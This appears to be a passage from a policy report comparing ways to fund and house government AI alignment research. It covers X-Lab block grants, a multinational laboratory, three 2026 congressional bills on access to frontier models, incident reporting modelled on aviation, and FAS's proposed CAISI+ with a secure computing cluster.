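The Institute for Progress proposes that the United States fund 25 independent "X-Labs" at $10–50 million a year each for seven years. The laboratories would employ their own staff and choose their own projects. Government agencies would select them for their scientific vision, leadership and ability to carry out their plans. The agencies could begin without new legislation by using "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from many of the ordinary rules on grants and contracts.

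There would be four kinds of award. The first funds basic science with few constraints, and the Institute describes it as a bet on people, not projects. A theory group working on debate would fit there. The second funds organisations that pass money on to early ideas, and could support something like the Alignment Project. The third pays to remove well-defined obstacles, such as a missing dataset. The fourth gives new teams $1–3 million over two years to plan a laboratory.

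The X-Lab proposal responds to the standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, which supports one senior scientist's project with about $600,000 a year for three to five years. Laboratories that depend on these grants rely on students and junior researchers, who soon leave. An X-Lab could keep engineers and scientists together for longer. One award would comfortably cover the 30 alignment researchers who would cost CAISI about $18 million a year, and it would last seven years, which is longer than a presidential term.

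The main drawback is that at most 70% of the laboratories could renew in the eighth year, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their grants even if all had done excellent work. X-Labs would therefore gain when other X-Labs failed, which would discourage them from sharing unfinished ideas, whereas scientists at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology gained when their colleagues succeeded. Proposals for alignment research would also have to compete for awards, since the Institute designed the programme for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

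A programme called AI Forge already aims to connect universities to the companies, though for a different mission. NSF, the main American funder of basic science, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run it with CAISI. It covers 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack, all chosen for their importance to national security. University teams would lead the projects, and a forum run by a non-profit would combine their expertise with the companies' models and computing. This could give fundamental researchers better access than an X-Lab would have. But the organisers plan to revisit the challenges every six months, so a five-year project would face about nine reviews of whether its subject still mattered.

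### A laboratory shared by several countries

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, founded by treaty in 1974, is an example of a laboratory shared by several countries. It employs its own staff, and a council of member states approves its programme and budget in five-year blocks. It can continue if one government leaves. Most scientists can stay for no more than nine years, which is much longer than a tour of duty at AISI but shorter than a career.

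An alignment laboratory of this kind could hire people who would never move to Whitehall, and any one election would affect it less. Canada and Australia already contribute to the Alignment Project, so governments have some experience of funding this work jointly. But setting up such a laboratory can take a long time. Scientists began discussing the European laboratory in the early 1960s, more than a decade before it opened.

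American policy on access would also affect a shared laboratory. If the United States stayed out, the companies might have to treat the laboratory as they treated AISI in September 2026. If the United States joined, it might end up deciding which models the other members' scientists could see. A shared laboratory therefore looks better suited to theory and research on open-weight models than to testing new models.

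### How the forms compare

The table compares each form with the conditions from Bell Labs. The entries on access assume that no new law requires companies to provide it.

| Form | Long funding | Mixed teams | Insulation from competitors | Access to models | User of the results | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a ministry | Two or three years | Yes, on public pay | Yes | Voluntary, with ministers' help | Ministers and companies | Closeness to power brings influence, but ministers can redirect the work overnight. |
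| Written into law | Still voted each year in the US | Yes, on public pay | Yes | Voluntary | Government and companies | Closure becomes harder, but legal duties may crowd out research. |
| Arm's length, like ARIA | Safe from early closure, not from cuts | Yes, with freer pay | Yes | Voluntary, with less help | Companies, if persuaded | Scientists gain freedom and lose influence. |
| Contractor-operated | Long contracts, yearly votes | Yes, in permanent jobs | Yes, with a neutral operator | Voluntary, but in secure buildings | The sponsoring department | Hiring is easier, but one customer still sets the programme. |
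| Block grants | Seven years | Yes | Yes, apart from rivalry over renewal | Whatever each laboratory negotiates | None built in | Researchers are free until the grant ends, and some good laboratories must close. |
| Shared by countries | About five years | Yes, from many countries | Yes | Depends on Washington | Member governments | No single government can end it, but it takes years to create. |

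Every form could provide mixed teams and insulation from competitors, so the choice is between longer funding and closeness to government. Testers need the government's help every time a company releases a model, while theorists mainly need several years to work without interference. Keeping both in one institute makes sense only if they learn a lot from each other, as Bell Labs' researchers and engineers did. Otherwise, the testers could stay in the ministry and the theorists could move to a body like ARIA.

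### Three bills on access

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were in Congress in early December 2026. All three would have given outsiders more access to frontier models, created a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would examine the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved. Of the three, this draft would do the most for research, because evaluators inside a company would be close to the training records and the engineers who could explain them, and would see models that outsiders may never use. But Hashim and colleagues describe the evaluators'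 job as testing. To do research, evaluators would also need permission to keep studying a model after approving it, and to publish general findings without revealing trade secrets.

The sponsors could still add those permissions. One of them, Don Beyer, was still asking experts for advice when they published an outline in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

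The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license. In the July version, the largest developers would each have to hire one and let it see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The verifier would use the records to judge whether the company was managing catastrophic risks adequately, but the summary describes no right for a public institute to use them for research.

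The version also had a practical weakness. It gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the version created this office in a single line of its definitions. With three sets of rules due within 180 days, the office would not have begun by starting a laboratory.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, again with independent organisations doing the verification. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas. A licensing requirement gives the government great influence just before release, when a company badly wants an answer. It does much less to help a scientist who wants to spend a year finding out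 why a model already on sale behaves oddly.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in early January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The Democrats behind most of these proposals will be in the majority, but the president could still veto the bills.

A law written for research could let approved scientists read and change the activations of models that a company had withdrawn from sale. Companies would find this access easier to give because old models are less commercially sensitive. Old models also no longer change, which suits long experiments. Testers would still need separate access to the newest models.

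### Whether a regulator can also be a laboratory

Critics usually object that a legal right of access would make companies less candid. At present, a developer can show CAISI an embarrassing fault and get help fixing it. If CAISI could use the same fault to block the model, the company's lawyers would want to review every conversation. Researchers might receive all the documents the law required but lose the engineers' informal explanations needed to understand them. The objection is especially strong against the SAFE AI Act, which would give CAISI power over how companies develop their models.

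Lieu's bill avoids the problem by keeping CAISI weak. Companies would not have to share any data with the centre, and no government agency could use the information they did share to regulate them.

If companies already leave out the worst news, as the complaints that ARI and other groups made to the Senate suggest, binding rules would not reduce candour much. They could also make honesty less of a disadvantage, because a company that disclosed a fault would know that its competitors had to disclose theirs.

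In American aviation, one agency regulates pilots and another collects their reports of mistakes. In 1975 the regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could also take away their licences. The following year NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and the regulator generally agrees not to use them for punishment, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

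An AI safety institute could collect and anonymise incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, while another agency did the regulating. The FRONTIER Act's separate under secretary might make that possible, if Congress left CAISI to do research. The arrangement would be harder to run for AI because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name would seldom hide its identity. The institute would also need its own access rights, or it would again depend on what companies chose to share.

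At least one developer has supported a stronger CAISI. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening it as part of a federal framework that would also override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI may have been willing to accept more scrutiny from an expert federal body in exchange for fewer state rules.

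Regulation and research would also compete for staff. Regulatory work has legal deadlines that research usually lacks, so a short-staffed manager will take people from the research. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. This uncertainty is also a reason to protect the research, since verifiers will have few tests to apply until someone develops them.

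### A larger CAISI with its own computers

FAS's proposed "CAISI+" would combine research, testing and emergency work but give each its own directorate, much as Kelly gave basic research its own unit. The research directorate would also fund outside work on alignment and control.

The emergency directorate might still dominate. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior security officials. A director with those duties would probably spend little time on complexity theory. FAS partly guards against this by proposing that the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, judge the quality of the centre's technical work. Scientists should give more credit for a difficult theorem than reviewers who count completed tests.

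The most unusual part of FAS's design is a core computing facility with no connection to outside networks. It would be built to protect the model weights it holds from attacks by the most capable states. Less sensitive work would run on computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

The secure cluster could be fairly small. FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Running all 512 for a year would provide about 4.5 million processor-hours, roughly three times UKRI's largest award on Isambard-AI. That is plenty for reading and changing a large model's activations, but far too little to train a frontier model.

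Owning the computers would not give CAISI+ the right to put a company's model on them. FAS suggests starting with the current voluntary agreements while the White House studies whether existing emergency laws could require access and whether Congress should add new powers. A secure facility would still help in negotiations, because a company can reasonably refuse to send its weights somewhere a foreign government could break into.

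FAS expected construction to begin only 12 to 18 months into the plan, and warned that the centre could not safely hold frontier models without a secure cluster. The research directorate could start sooner on theory, and on open-weight models run on the Energy Department's computers.
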